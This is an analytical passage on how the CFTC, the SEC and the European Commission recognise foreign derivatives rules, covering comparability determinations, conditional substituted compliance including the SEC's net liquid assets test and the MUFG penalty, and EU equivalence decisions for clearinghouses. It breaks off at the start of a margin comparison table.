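The CFTC did this work in a hurry. A July 2013 order had given foreign dealers in the six jurisdictions temporary relief from many American rules, and that relief would expire on 21 December at the latest. The commissioners voted on 20 December. The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ submitted its request on 20 September and sent corrections and additional materials on 16 December, which left the agency four days to consider them.

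Chairman Gary Gensler and Commissioners Bart Chilton and Mark Wetjen voted in favour. Scott O'Malia cast the only vote against. He supported the findings the agency did make, but complained that the full Commission had received the foreign regulators' comments on the drafts only a few days earlier. The agency was also asking foreign supervisors to accept its decision before it had concluded the memoranda of understanding on how the two sides would cooperate. He would have extended the temporary relief and used the time to negotiate.

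His main objection to the method was that the CFTC had adopted "a narrow rule-by-rule approach". Earlier that year, the agency had reached an agreement in the OTC Derivatives Regulators Group that he understood to call for judging broad categories, and he thought the narrow approach broke it. He cited Japan's documentation rules as an example, where the agency had accepted some paragraphs of a single regulation and left out others. He also accused it of picking foreign rules identical to its own and avoiding those that needed a real analysis of gaps.

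The majority described the same work differently, saying they had reviewed each foreign provision submitted to them and compared its "intended outcome" with the CFTC's own objectives. The two accounts are compatible, since O'Malia was right about the unit of comparison and the majority were right that they had not demanded identical text. His charge that the agency had picked only identical rules fits portfolio reconciliation well, but it doesn't fit the general duties that the agency accepted from the EU and Australia. Still, by their own description, the majority had looked at what the foreign rules were meant to achieve, not at what they had achieved. Much of the new regulation was only months old, so there may have been few results to look at.

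J. Christopher Giancarlo, who became chairman in 2017, returned to O'Malia's complaint in an October 2018 white paper, *Cross-Border Swaps Regulation Version 2.0*. He considered the agency's rule-by-rule analysis somewhat arbitrary and objected that it left firms subject to a patchwork of American and foreign rules. He wanted the CFTC to compare outcomes flexibly and to defer much more widely to countries that had carried out the G20's reforms.

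Giancarlo's argument about the patchwork is somewhat persuasive, because a European dealer in 2014 could follow EU law on valuation terms in its contracts but needed American law for most of the other terms in the same documents. He was less persuasive about evidence. An authority that judges a whole category doesn't have to match each paragraph, but it doesn't learn from that judgment whether the foreign rules work.

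### The 2020 rule and the capital determinations

By then the CFTC had already tried judging a foreign regime element by element. In its *Comparability Determination for Japan* (2016), it separately assessed each element of Japan's margin rules for uncleared swaps, such as which products the rules cover and how firms calculate margin.

In July 2020 the commissioners voted three to two for a binding cross-border rule, which replaced much of the 2013 guidance for dealers. Under it the CFTC may find some or all of a country's standards comparable. The factors it may consider are:

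- the scope and objectives of the foreign standards;
- whether, despite differences, they achieve comparable regulatory outcomes;
- the foreign authority's ability to supervise and enforce compliance;
- whether that authority has a memorandum of understanding or similar arrangement with the CFTC.

The listed factors no longer include comprehensiveness but now include comparable outcomes. The rule does not specify how to measure those outcomes. It left the 2013 determinations in force and did not cover clearing, trade execution or swap data reporting.

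The CFTC's practice changed most clearly on capital, which it could not assess in 2013. It adopted its own capital rules for swap dealers in 2020. In August 2022 the CFTC (2022) proposed to let Japanese dealers that are not banks satisfy certain capital and financial reporting requirements by following Japanese law. Japan's Financial Services Agency had applied for this order, whereas a bank had made the 2013 request. The CFTC approved the final order in June 2024, together with orders for Mexico, the United Kingdom, and France and Germany within the EU. The decision came almost two years after the proposal, whereas the CFTC had decided the 2013 Japanese request three months after the application.

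In these orders the CFTC judged capital requirements as a category, so stronger requirements in one area could make up for gaps in another. American rules require certain dealers to hold capital equal to at least 8% of the margin on their uncleared swaps. EU law has no direct counterpart, but the CFTC found the outcomes comparable because EU rules impose other capital charges, including one for operational risk, that the American formula does not contain in the same form. Under the 2013 template, the missing 8% floor would probably have become an exception. The CFTC did add a condition that dealers hold at least $20 million in regulatory capital, a minimum from its own rules.

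This is closer to an outcome test than anything in the 2013 notices. It suits capital rules because both sides state their requirements as amounts of money, so officials can estimate how much the same dealer would have to hold under each regime. Officials would find it harder to compare the independence of a compliance officer or the quality of a recovery plan.

CFTC findings from both periods still apply in 2026. A dealer in Frankfurt reconciles its portfolios under a 2013 finding about one regulation, and a German nonbank dealer can rely on a 2024 finding about capital rules as a whole.

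## How the SEC attached conditions to fill gaps in foreign rules

The SEC recognised foreign rules on security-based swaps after the CFTC had recognised foreign rules on other swaps, and it used a different method. In its December 2020 order for Germany, the SEC assessed requirements in groups and accepted many differences of detail. Where a difference seemed likely to change the result, the agency usually attached a condition instead of refusing recognition. In 2025 a UK dealer had to pay $9.8 million after overlooking several such conditions.

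### Rule 3a71-6

The SEC adopted the governing rule, Rule 3a71-6 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, in April 2016. At first it covered business conduct and chief compliance officers. The SEC added capital and margin in June 2019. The SEC (2019) then added record-keeping, reporting and notices of financial trouble. In a rule published in February 2020, the SEC (2020) added portfolio reconciliation, portfolio compression and contract documentation.

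Under rule 3a71-6, the SEC may recognise foreign requirements with or without conditions. It must first find them comparable to its own, after considering their scope and objectives and how effectively the foreign authority supervises compliance and enforces them. It also needs a memorandum of understanding with that authority. A foreign authority that applies must give "adequate assurances" that no local law or policy would stop a dealer from promptly opening its books to the SEC or admitting SEC inspectors.

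The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection With Certain Requirements* (2021), which covers France, explains the reasoning behind the "holistic approach". Other countries may reach the same outcomes with more or fewer specific requirements than the SEC has, and their rules may reflect local business practices. But supervision has to cover the business in question, so the SEC would find it difficult to recognise a regime whose supervisors ignored a dealer's cross-border trades.

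A foreign dealer cannot satisfy some American rules by following foreign ones. It must register with the SEC and obey the SEC's antifraud rules directly. It must also directly obey American rules on segregating customers' assets, clearing a swap when the counterparty chooses clearing, reporting swaps to regulators and the public, registering offerings of securities, and trading with clients outside a legal category made up mostly of institutions and wealthy investors.

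### The German order of December 2020

The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection with Certain Requirements* (2020) for Germany sorts the American requirements into four groups: risk control, internal supervision and compliance, protection of counterparties, and books and records. BaFin did not ask for recognition of capital and margin rules for nonbank dealers until the following August.

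The risk-control group covers internal risk management, written confirmation of trades, portfolio reconciliation with dispute reports, compression and contract documentation. The SEC first identified the outcome these rules achieve together, which is market stability through sound management of dealers' risks. It found that German and EU rules "taken as a whole" produce a comparable outcome. But it also made a separate finding on each of the five subjects and listed the German or EU provisions that a dealer must obey to benefit from that finding. The SEC therefore often compared smaller sets of rules than the word "holistic" suggests.

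EU firms can wait much longer than American dealers before reporting a dispute, a difference the CFTC passed over in 2013. The SEC described both rules and concluded that they produce comparable outcomes, but it gave no figures on disputes to support this. It added a condition that dealers send it the reports they already send to EU supervisors, which gives the SEC access to the reports but doesn't make them arrive sooner.

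The SEC's reasoning was better on contract notices about American insolvency law, which the CFTC had simply excluded from its finding for Japan. German and EU rules do not require these notices. The SEC considered who needs them and let dealers omit them unless the counterparty was a US person, because American insolvency procedures would not affect most other counterparties.

The order's general conditions mostly deal with cases where even a good foreign rule wouldn't apply to the trade in question.

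| Condition | What it requires | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| "Subject to and complies with" | The listed foreign rules apply to the dealer's business, and the dealer obeys them | A branch outside the EU may fall outside the rule |
| EU legal definitions | The dealer, its client, the swap and the service each fall within the relevant EU definition | The rule may exist but not cover this kind of business |
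| Responsible supervisor | BaFin is responsible for enforcing the relevant rules on investment services and market abuse | EU law may give the job to another member state's authority |
| Memorandum | The agreement between BaFin and the SEC is in force when the dealer relies on the order | The SEC could lose access to information |
| Notice | The dealer tells the SEC in writing that it intends to rely on the order | The SEC would not know which rules to check |

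Another condition covers internal supervision. A German dealer's compliance staff have to enforce German and EU law, but some American duties still apply to the dealer, including the SEC's conditions. The dealer must therefore run its home compliance programme as if German and EU law also required it to meet those American duties. It must also send the SEC certain compliance reports each year, in English and certified under penalty of law.

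### The orders of 2021

The SEC issued similar orders for France and the United Kingdom in July 2021 and for Switzerland and Spain that autumn. The holistic approach left the SEC room to decide which foreign rules a finding would depend on. SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry, had wanted the German finding on trade confirmations to depend only on the EU's EMIR regulation, as the CFTC's finding did. The SEC refused, reasoning that a holistic comparison should reflect all of a jurisdiction's relevant requirements, so dealers also had to follow the confirmation rules in the MiFID directive.

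Seven months later, in the French order, the SEC dropped the MiFID confirmation rules as duplicative and difficult to apply to some branches. But it kept an EMIR rule that dealers must have procedures for reporting each month how many trades have gone unconfirmed for more than five business days. SIFMA wanted this rule removed because American law has no such requirement, and the SEC again answered that a holistic approach considers the whole foreign framework. A dealer could hardly have predicted from that approach that the SEC would drop the MiFID rules but keep the EMIR one.

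EMIR alone also left a gap in trade confirmation. It requires both parties to confirm a trade, but in most cases this duty applies only to parties established in the EU, so an American client would be exempt. The SEC required French dealers to treat every counterparty as if it were an EU firm, so they must document both sides' agreement to the terms wherever the client is based.

The SEC also used a condition to secure closer supervision. France's markets authority, the AMF, sorts investment firms into four tiers and gives the first tier the most attention. SEC staff learned that the AMF would place every dealer using the order in that tier, and the SEC made this a requirement in its definition of an eligible firm. The condition ensures that the AMF monitors these dealers, but it does not show how well French supervision has worked.

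### The capital condition

Capital rules caused the longest dispute. The SEC's capital rule for these dealers, which applies only to those without a US banking regulator, is mainly a test of liquidity. A dealer starts with its net worth and deducts assets it could not quickly turn into cash, such as buildings and most unsecured loans. If it uses its own risk models, it must have at least $100 million left at this point. The dealer then deducts a "haircut", an amount for possible losses on its securities and other positions. The remainder must exceed the greater of $20 million and an amount set by a ratio.

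A dealer that passes the test has more than one dollar of highly liquid assets for every dollar it owes, not counting subordinated debt, which it repays only after its other debts. If its business fails, the dealer should be able to pay those other debts and close without formal insolvency proceedings.

European dealers follow Basel, the international capital standard for banks. It weights each asset by its risk and requires capital equal to at least 8% of the weighted total. Since banks exist to make loans, it allows a firm to count many illiquid assets towards its capital. The firm can also count initial margin, the collateral that it has given to a counterparty and cannot use for anything else. Under the American rule, that margin counts only if an affiliate has lent the dealer the money and bears the risk that the counterparty will not return it.

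EU law has separate rules on liquidity. Dealers must hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, fund their long-term obligations from stable sources, and run stress tests. The SEC gave them credit for this, but none of these rules requires liquid assets to exceed liabilities. It therefore added what it called a simplified net liquid assets test. Let L be the market value of the dealer's liquid assets, B its liabilities and W its risk-weighted assets. The dealer must satisfy both of these:

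L − B ≥ $100 million

L − B − W/12.5 ≥ $20 million

Dividing W by 12.5 gives the haircut, which is 8% of W. The dealer must also record the calculation every quarter, keep the record for three years and tell the SEC within 24 hours if it fails the test.

The SEC gave the example of a dealer with $595 million of liquid assets, $5 million of illiquid assets, $450 million of liabilities and $400 million of risk-weighted assets. Its liquid assets exceed its liabilities by $145 million, or $113 million after the $32 million haircut, so it passes. If it posts $55 million of its liquid assets as initial margin without a loan from an affiliate, the excess before the haircut falls to $90 million and it fails. Yet its net worth is still $150 million, far more than the $32 million of capital Basel's 8% minimum would require on the same risk-weighted assets.

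### What commenters changed

The SEC first asked for comments on such a test in April 2021. In that proposed version, liquid assets had to cover only the debts due within a year, and the dealer also needed $100 million of equity capital "composed of highly liquid assets". SIFMA replied that this was unclear, because equity and assets are on opposite sides of a balance sheet. It also said that European firms would have to reclassify everything they owned to fit the SEC's definitions. The SEC then redefined liquid assets to match the categories in firms' published accounts, and based the haircut on risk weights that the firms already calculated. But it extended the test to all liabilities, whenever they fall due.

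SIFMA and Morgan Stanley asked for further changes. In October the SEC (2021) made three, which apply to German, French and UK dealers:

- B no longer includes subordinated debt that qualifies as Tier 2 capital, a secondary layer of capital under the Basel standard. The American rule treats similar debt as capital.
- W can leave out illiquid assets, which L already excludes. The earlier formula had in effect deducted them twice.
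- W can leave out charges for operational risk, such as losses from system failures, because the American rule has no such charge for dealers that use models.

If $40 million of the example dealer's liabilities were Tier 2 subordinated debt, its excess would rise from $90 million to $130 million and it would pass.

The SEC refused two other requests. It would not exclude debt that EU law requires firms to issue so that the authorities can write it down in a crisis, because that debt does not count as capital under Basel. It also rejected the request for German dealers whose supervisors had waived the capital rules because the parent company was subject to them. SIFMA argued that supervisors grant these waivers only if money can move freely from parent to dealer. Under an outcome test, the SEC would have checked whether that was true. Instead, it reasoned that the dealer itself must follow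 the home rules and that the American rule has no comparable waiver.

The SEC had some evidence of results. SIFMA had supplied balance-sheet figures for six UK dealers, and SEC staff examined the public accounts of large investment firms in the UK and France. These firms reported liquid assets that exceeded their liabilities, in most cases by well over $100 million. SIFMA therefore thought the condition was unnecessary. The SEC answered that the firms might not stay liquid and that others might register later.

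That answer is reasonable, but it means the SEC compared what each regime guarantees and gave less weight to what firms under it do. The SEC also treated liquidity as a core element, since stress testing could not make up for the missing liquidity requirement. The CFTC took a different view of capital in 2024, when it let other EU capital charges offset the absence of an American minimum.

The SEC handled margin similarly. EU and American law exempt different counterparties from posting it. To "close the gap", the SEC required dealers to collect margin from any counterparty that the American rule would not exempt.

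### Better Markets' objections

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that the need for conditions showed French rules had failed the test. It described the conditions as "ad hoc, custom-made rules to supplement inadequate rules of other jurisdictions". It urged the SEC to consider refusing recognition on capital altogether. It also said every approval should rest on evidence that the outcomes would be "substantially similar" and protect the US financial system.

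The SEC replied that its rule expressly allows conditional recognition, and that many of the conditions only ensure that French and EU law applies to the business in question. It conceded that others were meant to improve comparability. It said it had already considered the safety of the financial system when it wrote its own rules, so it only had to compare the foreign rules with them. As evidence, it cited its close reading of the foreign requirements and its memoranda with foreign authorities, which provide for sharing information about changes in law and supervision.

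SIFMA made the opposite criticism of the capital condition. It said that the SEC was substituting its own judgement for that of French and EU authorities, and that other regulators might respond by refusing to defer to the SEC.

The SEC is right that it may attach conditions, but Better Markets had a point that a favourable decision then reveals little about the foreign rules themselves. In the notation used earlier, a regulator using an outcome test judges R(F), the result of the foreign rules. Once the SEC adds a set of conditions C, it is judging R(F + C) instead, and almost any regime could pass with enough conditions. The conditions are more informative than the approval, because they show where the SEC thought the foreign rules fell short.

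Better Markets was also right to ask for more evidence. A close reading can establish what a law requires, but the SEC learned something about capital from the balance-sheet figures that it could not have learned from the legal texts.

### Why a missed condition violates US law

Under substituted compliance, the American duty still applies, but a dealer can meet it by following the foreign rule and the SEC's conditions. A dealer that breaks the foreign rule or misses a condition violates US law unless it has also complied with the American rule directly.

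SIFMA worried that dealers subject to stricter rules at home could break those rules while still meeting every American requirement. It asked the SEC to promise not to treat this as a violation if the foreign regulator had found no breach. The SEC declined, saying it would consider foreign regulators' views but had to decide for itself whether a dealer had complied.

MUFG Securities EMEA, a UK subsidiary of a Japanese banking group, registered with the SEC in November 2021 and chose substituted compliance for capital, among other subjects. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), SEC staff asked in November 2023 for two of the firm's quarterly liquidity records. Six weeks later the firm replied that it had never made any and had not known it had to. In January 2024 it produced one calculation, which overstated its net liquid assets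 by about 80%.

The firm eventually tested 11 past quarter-ends and reported that it had held enough liquid assets at every one. This did not help, because the condition required it to make the records at the time. It had therefore lost substituted compliance for capital, and the SEC had linked other permissions to that one:

1. **Capital records.** The firm should have calculated its capital under the American formula at least monthly, and had not.
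2. **Monthly reports.** It should have filed full American capital figures. It had filed the simplified reports meant for firms using substituted compliance, whose format is the subject of separate orders listed in the SEC's *Other Substituted Compliance Orders and Staff Statements* (2024).
3. **Public and annual reports.** It should have prepared these under American accounting principles, and had not.

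The firm had also sent the SEC its 2022 compliance reports 11 to 21 months after giving them to its own management, when the limit was 15 days. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to meet a UK requirement for effective risk management, because it had not managed the risk of missing the American liquidity condition. The SEC's order cites no such finding by a UK regulator, and the agency had made clear in 2021 that it did not need one.

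MUFG Securities EMEA settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. NYU Law's enforcement database entry, *MUFG Securities EMEA plc*, records a civil penalty of $9.8 million. The SEC did not charge the firm with holding too little capital. *SEC and Security-Based Swap Substituted Compliance* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the case as the first of its kind.

The firm would have passed the test, but without the paperwork, neither it nor the SEC knew that for more than two years. The firm had also stated in its registration documents that it had procedures in place to meet the conditions, which was untrue. For these reasons, the penalty may be less harsh than it seems.

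### Whether the conditions restore rule-by-rule matching

Three weeks after the penalty, MUFG Securities EMEA filed its *Amended Notice of Reliance on Substituted Compliance* (2025). It is a table of 58 lines, most of which pair an American rule or part of a rule with the paragraph of the UK order that the firm relies on. Of the 58 lines, 44 concern record-keeping and reporting. Much of the detail that makes this look a lot like a rule-by-rule test is there because the industry asked for it. SIFMA wanted dealers to be able to choose which record-keeping rules to follow directly. The SEC agreed, and then linked the records to the capital and margin rules so that dealers could not avoid reporting to it by mixing the two systems.

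The table also records only what the firm chose. The SEC offered that choice without demanding a foreign match for every American requirement. For example, it accepted slower dispute reports and excused dealers from some insolvency notices. Conditions that make foreign law apply to a trade, or require dealers to send the SEC an existing report, add little from American rules.

The capital and margin conditions, by contrast, restore the central part of the American rule, so a dealer must satisfy both its home rules and a version of the American ones. The dealer still saves some work because it can use its existing accounts and risk weights. But its home supervisor has no reason to check a condition that exists only in an American order, and the dealer's compliance staff may not know about it. MUFG Securities EMEA's compliance programme followed UK law and left out the liquidity test for almost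 three years.

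## How the European Commission decides that foreign financial rules are equivalent

The SEC's orders for foreign dealers all rest on a single rule, whereas the European Commission's equivalence decisions rest on about 15 EU financial laws. Each law has a provision for accepting foreign rules, with its own criteria and benefits for firms. The Commission says it compares results, not wording, but it has wide discretion over what to do with the comparison.

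### Many laws and three recurring criteria

By February 2017 the Commission had adopted 212 equivalence decisions covering 32 jurisdictions, according to its staff paper *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017). Japan had the most, with 17, followed by the United States and Canada with 16 each.

The counts are high because a country needs a separate decision for each purpose. A decision on accounting standards lets a foreign company publish its accounts in the EU under its home rules. A decision on bank regulation can reduce the capital that EU banks must hold against their exposures in the country. Under EMIR, the EU's derivatives regulation, a decision allows the country's clearinghouses to apply to serve EU firms. Some EU laws, such as those on payments, have no equivalence provision.

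Most provisions require the Commission to check some or all of the following:

1. the foreign requirements are legally binding;
2. the foreign authorities supervise firms effectively and enforce the requirements;
3. the foreign rules and supervision achieve the same results as those of the EU.

Some laws add criteria, such as protection of professional secrets, controls on money laundering or compliance with OECD tax standards. For clearinghouses, EMIR also requires the foreign country to have an effective system for recognising clearinghouses from abroad. This requirement helps EU clearinghouses win business in other countries but does not make foreign clearinghouses safer. The staff paper concedes that the provisions are not always coherent, particularly on whether the Commission must examine supervision as closely as it examines rules.

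For a clearinghouse, the route to recognition has five steps:

1. The Commission asks ESMA for technical advice on the country.
2. ESMA compares the country's rules and supervision with EMIR.
3. The Commission makes its own assessment, in discussion with the foreign authorities, and drafts an implementing act, a binding decision that puts an existing law into effect.
4. A committee of member states' representatives votes on the draft. The European Parliament can send observers but has no formal role.
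5. ESMA decides whether to recognise each clearinghouse that applies. It needs a cooperation agreement with the home authority, which must itself have authorised the clearinghouse and be supervising it effectively.

ESMA's advice does not bind the Commission. A country may ask for an assessment, but it has no right to one, or to a favourable decision, even if it believes it meets every criterion.

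### ESMA's three grades

On 3 September 2013 ESMA (2013) announced its first advice on equivalence under EMIR, covering Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. It found the Australian and Swiss regimes for clearinghouses equivalent and the other four conditionally equivalent, as Hedgeweek reported. Advice on Canada, India and South Korea followed that autumn, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA delivers second set of advice on EMIR equivalence*.

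ESMA graded the subjects within a regime separately. The consultancy JWG describes the American results in *EU US OTC equivalency or just another regulatory tug of war*:

| Subject | ESMA's finding on US rules |
|---|---|
| Supervision and enforcement | Equivalent |
| Mandatory clearing, trade confirmation, portfolio reconciliation, portfolio compression | Conditionally equivalent |
| Clearinghouses | Conditionally equivalent |
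| Trade repositories (databases of reported trades) | Conditionally equivalent |
| Dispute resolution | Not equivalent |
| Margin and capital for uncleared trades | No finding until the US rules were final |

These grades were based on annexes with hundreds of rows comparing individual rules. "Conditionally equivalent" meant that firms could rely on American rules only if they also met a specified EU standard. For portfolio reconciliation, an American firm had to treat EU financial firms and large non-financial firms as if they were swap dealers. This closed a gap in scope that the CFTC did not address when it compared the same two rules three months later. The CFTC had less reason to, because the EU's stricter schedule applied to more firms.

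The two authorities differed more sharply on dispute resolution. In July 2013 the CFTC's staff called the EU rules "essentially identical" to the American ones, but in September ESMA found the American rules not equivalent. Both could be right, because if one rule requires everything that another does and more, complying with the first satisfies the second, but not the other way round. One authority's assessment is therefore poor evidence of what the other should conclude.

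ESMA advised the Commission to accept American clearinghouses on the condition that their own binding internal policies were "broadly equivalent" to EMIR's requirements, as Hamilton (2013) explains in *ESMA advises European Commission that U.S. Derivatives Regulatory Regime is Broadly Equivalent*. The condition applied to areas including risk committees, business continuity, margin, default funds, liquidity, collateral, investments and stress tests. A clearinghouse that later weakened those policies would lose recognition. JWG concluded that American clearinghouses would have to comply with EMIR "practically across the board".

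ESMA's grades, much like the CFTC's, depended mainly on a comparison of requirements, although ESMA described its approach as holistic and based on objectives. It looked beyond the text of the rules in one respect, by considering how well American regulators supervised their markets. It judged this supervision effective but warned that neither the SEC nor the CFTC had enough secure funding for long-term projects such as new market surveillance systems.

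ESMA's advice did not immediately exempt firms from EU rules. Shearman & Sterling's *ESMA Advice On Third-Country Equivalence Under EMIR* (2013) told clients that anyone dealing with European counterparties still had to meet the EU's requirements on reconciliation and disputes by 15 September. As of February 2017, the Commission had not yet adopted any equivalence decision on EMIR's rules for individual trades.

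### Why Singapore passed without conditions

The Commission's decision on Singapore shows how far its method can depart from ESMA's. ESMA had identified several differences between Singapore's clearinghouse rules and EMIR, and graded the rules conditionally equivalent. *Commission Implementing Decision of 30 October 2014* (2014) acknowledges these differences but accepts the regime without requiring clearinghouses to adopt any EU standard.

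The Commission's reasoning began with the result it wanted, which was that EU firms should face no more risk in a Singaporean clearinghouse than in a European one. It reasoned that this risk depends on two things: the danger inherent in the market and the amount of it that regulation removes. Let K be the inherent risk and M the reduction that the rules achieve. Singapore passes if:

K(Singapore) − M(Singapore) ≤ K(EU) − M(EU)

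Suppose the EU market starts with 100 units of risk and EMIR removes 90, leaving 10. A market that starts with 15 units can reach the same level with rules that remove five. The Commission argued that milder rules could produce an equivalent outcome in Singapore because the value of trades cleared there over three years was less than 1% of the value cleared in the EU's largest financial centres (the member states that belong to the G10 group).

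This is an outcome test, which explains why a regime may pass despite weaker rules. But market size is a doubtful measure of K. A bank's potential losses in a clearinghouse depend on how much it has at stake there and how well the clearinghouse manages its risks, so a small, badly run clearinghouse may be more dangerous to its members than a large, well-run one. Market size is better evidence of the danger to the EU financial system as a whole, because the failure of a market that few European firms use would do the system little harm.

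The Commission had no figures for M either. It relied on the structure of Singapore's law, in which each clearinghouse's internal rules supplement broad statutory duties. These internal rules, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore can reject or alter, put international standards into practice. The Commission judged supervision similarly, by listing the authority's powers to issue directions, impose penalties and revoke licences, but it cited no case in which the authority had used them.

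### Scrutiny in proportion to risk

The 2017 staff paper turned this reasoning into a general policy. It described the assessment as a comparison of regulatory and supervisory results, "not a word-for-word sameness of legal texts". The Commission first identifies the risks that closer ties with the country would bring to the EU, then applies the criteria in proportion to them. A "high-impact" country, whose firms EU markets would use heavily, gets more scrutiny than a small one. The Commission would normally reassess a country if the EU's exposure to it later grew. The Commission's 2019 communication on equivalence kept this approach and put more emphasis on monitoring countries after recognition.

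When applying the outcome test, the Commission is less tolerant of shortfalls when the potential damage is greater. This is sensible, because wrongly accepting a major financial centre's rules could harm the whole EU, while the same mistake about a minor centre would do much less damage. It also means that two countries with identical rules can receive different decisions, so a foreign government cannot learn what it needs to do just by reading an earlier decision about another country.

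Since a 2019 reform of EMIR, ESMA has sorted foreign clearinghouses by their importance to the EU. One indicator is whether EU firms have placed more than €25 billion with the clearinghouse in margin and default fund contributions, which measures exposure more directly than market size does. Clearinghouses that ESMA considers systemically important must comply with EMIR itself, although ESMA can count compliance with matching home rules toward this requirement.

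### The UK, US and Swiss clearinghouse decisions

In *The European Commission's Equivalence Decisions for Third‑Country Central Counterparties* (*European Business Organization Law Review*, 2025), Florence De Houwer and Joeri De Smet examined how the Commission has applied its method to larger markets. They compared its decisions on the United Kingdom, the United States and Switzerland with each country's law. They took EMIR's three conditions for clearinghouses in turn (equivalent binding rules, effective supervision and a system for recognising foreign clearinghouses) and looked for patterns across the countries.

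They found that the Commission was strict about prudential rules, which ensure that a clearinghouse can absorb losses when a member defaults. On these it demanded, and got, near-identical requirements:

- The UK kept EMIR as domestic law after leaving the EU and had made no substantive changes. It even adopted the 2019 sorting system for foreign clearinghouses, which the EU introduced as Brexit approached.
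- Switzerland amended its National Bank Ordinance in 2013, partly to secure equivalence. The Swiss National Bank then advised that the ordinance, which is less detailed than EMIR, should be read in the light of EMIR.
- The United States kept its own rules, but the Commission accepted only clearinghouses that wrote certain stricter EU standards, including some on margin, into their internal rules.

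The Commission was much more flexible about how other countries recognize foreign clearinghouses. The United States has no real equivalent of the EU's procedure and generally expects foreign clearinghouses to register with the SEC or CFTC, which may then exempt them from some requirements or accept compliance with home rules. The Commission accepted this because EU clearinghouses could reach the American market in practice. It also accepted the UK's system, despite complaining that the Bank of England's broad power to withdraw temporary recognition created legal uncertainty. De Houwer and De Smet call the Commission "a negotiator with two faces" because it insists on EU standards for some matters and settles for workable compromises on others.

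The evidence of strictness is weaker for the UK than for the other two. British rules matched EMIR because the UK had inherited them, so the match does not show what the Commission would have demanded of a country that started with different rules. All three jurisdictions also succeeded, so comparing them cannot show which differences would have led to a refusal. The Commission found Singapore's rules equivalent, though Singapore was not in the sample, despite differences that ESMA had wanted clearinghouses to make up for in their own rules.

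The American decisions also raise the question of whether the Commission scales its scrutiny to risk. At the time of the study, ESMA had recognised eight American clearinghouses and classed none as systemically important. Yet the Commission had required EU standards on margin. It may have been responding to the size of the American market, but by ESMA's later measure of exposure, these clearinghouses were not a major threat to the EU.

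### Whether discretion makes the test political

Critics say that the Commission uses equivalence as a bargaining chip, and its own documents partly support them. The 2017 staff paper states that the Commission must take account of "wider external policy priorities and concerns" and may refuse equivalence at its discretion. In 2016 Stefan Hoffmann of the Swiss Bankers Association told a House of Lords committee that decisions depended partly on the "overall mood and climate". His members stood to gain from easier access to the EU, but his claim is consistent with what happened in 2019, when the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty.

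Brexit also suggests that equivalence depends on more than the quality of a country's rules and supervision. In *Esma navigates a Brexit maze over equivalence*, the trade publication Risk.net recalled hearing in March 2017, three months before the exit talks opened, that fear of weakening the EU's negotiating position had paralysed equivalence decisions at ESMA. That is hearsay, but the Commission's treatment of British clearinghouses is on the record. On quality alone, the UK should have had the easiest case of any country, because it had kept the EU's rules and the Bank of England had supervised British clearinghouses under EMIR until Brexit. Yet the Commission granted equivalence only for a limited period. It has extended that period more than once, most recently in January 2025, and the decision now expires on 30 June 2028.

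The Commission said it wanted to give EU clearinghouses time to build up their own capacity. One British clearinghouse handled about 90% of euro-denominated OTC interest-rate derivatives. In 2022 the Commission had concluded that the costs of cutting off British clearinghouses would outweigh the benefits, but that relying on them was still dangerous, especially in a crisis. EU banks opposed the plan to move this clearing because they expected higher costs.

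De Houwer and De Smet treat the UK decision as both a political instrument and a practical solution. The concern about concentration is a legitimate one about financial stability, not a finding about British rules, although moving the business would also benefit the EU's own clearing industry. The UK would have passed both an outcome test and a rule-by-rule test, and the Commission could have set the same time limit after either one. Changing the test would not have removed the political element in this case, which came from the Commission's power to withhold or limit equivalence.

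The Commission's defence is that equivalence exists to manage risk and is "not a vehicle for liberalising international trade". When the EU relies on a foreign supervisor, it accepts risks that it cannot fully control, so it needs to consider the size of the foreign market, that market's links with the EU and the chance that firms will use it to avoid EU rules. The staff paper also says that the Commission can adopt a decision only after the country has met all the criteria. On paper, then, the Commission can reject a regime for political reasons even if it meets the criteria, but cannot accept one that fails them. This protects the EU from wrongly accepting a regime, but it also leads to some wrongful rejections.

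However, the safeguard is weak if the criteria can be read loosely. The Commission had to read the recognition condition generously for the United States to satisfy it, and it could stretch "same results" in a similar way for a country it wanted to please. Courts offer little protection against misuse in either direction. A firm must normally show that a decision directly concerns it before it can sue, and De Houwer and De Smet cite research concluding that a challenge to the Commission's discretion would be unlikely to succeed.

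The policy was much the same at the end of 2025. On its website, updated that December, the European Commission lists the same three criteria and adds that decisions must protect fair competition and fit the EU's external policy, for example on sanctions. Time limits remain common. That month the EU published a renewal of provisional equivalence for the insurance solvency regimes of Brazil, Japan and Mexico.

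The 2017 staff paper acknowledged complaints that the process was hard to predict and said the Commission now gave foreign authorities standard information and indicative timelines at the outset. For clearinghouses, EMIR also empowers the Commission to adopt a list of the criteria it uses to judge equivalence, but the Commission had not adopted one when De Houwer and De Smet finished their study in 2025.

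## The US–EU dispute over clearinghouse margin, 2013–2016

The European Commission approved Singapore's clearinghouse rules in October 2014 but did not approve the CFTC's until March 2016. The main obstacle was the margin that clearinghouses collect on futures. American rules let a clearinghouse assume that it could close out a failed member's futures in one day, while EU rules required it to assume at least two. For customers' positions, the EU rule often left the clearinghouse with less money, even though assuming two days sounds safer.

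### How a clearinghouse sets initial margin

When a member fails, the clearinghouse has to honour the member's contracts until it can sell them or transfer them to another member. It loses money if prices move against it in the meantime. Initial margin is the collateral it collects in advance to cover that loss.

The amount of margin depends partly on the liquidation period, the time the clearinghouse expects to need to dispose of the contracts. Under the EU standard, this period starts at the last collection of margin before the default and includes the time needed to plan and carry out the sale. The amount also depends on the confidence level, the share of such periods in which the margin should cover the loss. At 99%, losses should exceed the margin in about one period in 100.

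Most customers use a clearinghouse through a clearing member, usually a bank or broker, which may pool their positions in one account. Under gross collection, the member must pass on enough margin to cover each customer's position separately. Under net collection, customers' opposite positions cancel out, so the member passes on only enough to cover what remains and can keep the rest of the margin its customers have paid.

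The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016), which approved the CFTC's regime, describes most of the differences between the US and EU rules. The confidence levels below come from CFTC Regulation 39.13 and Article 24 of the EU's technical standards for clearinghouses.

| | CFTC rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum liquidation period, futures | One day | Two days |
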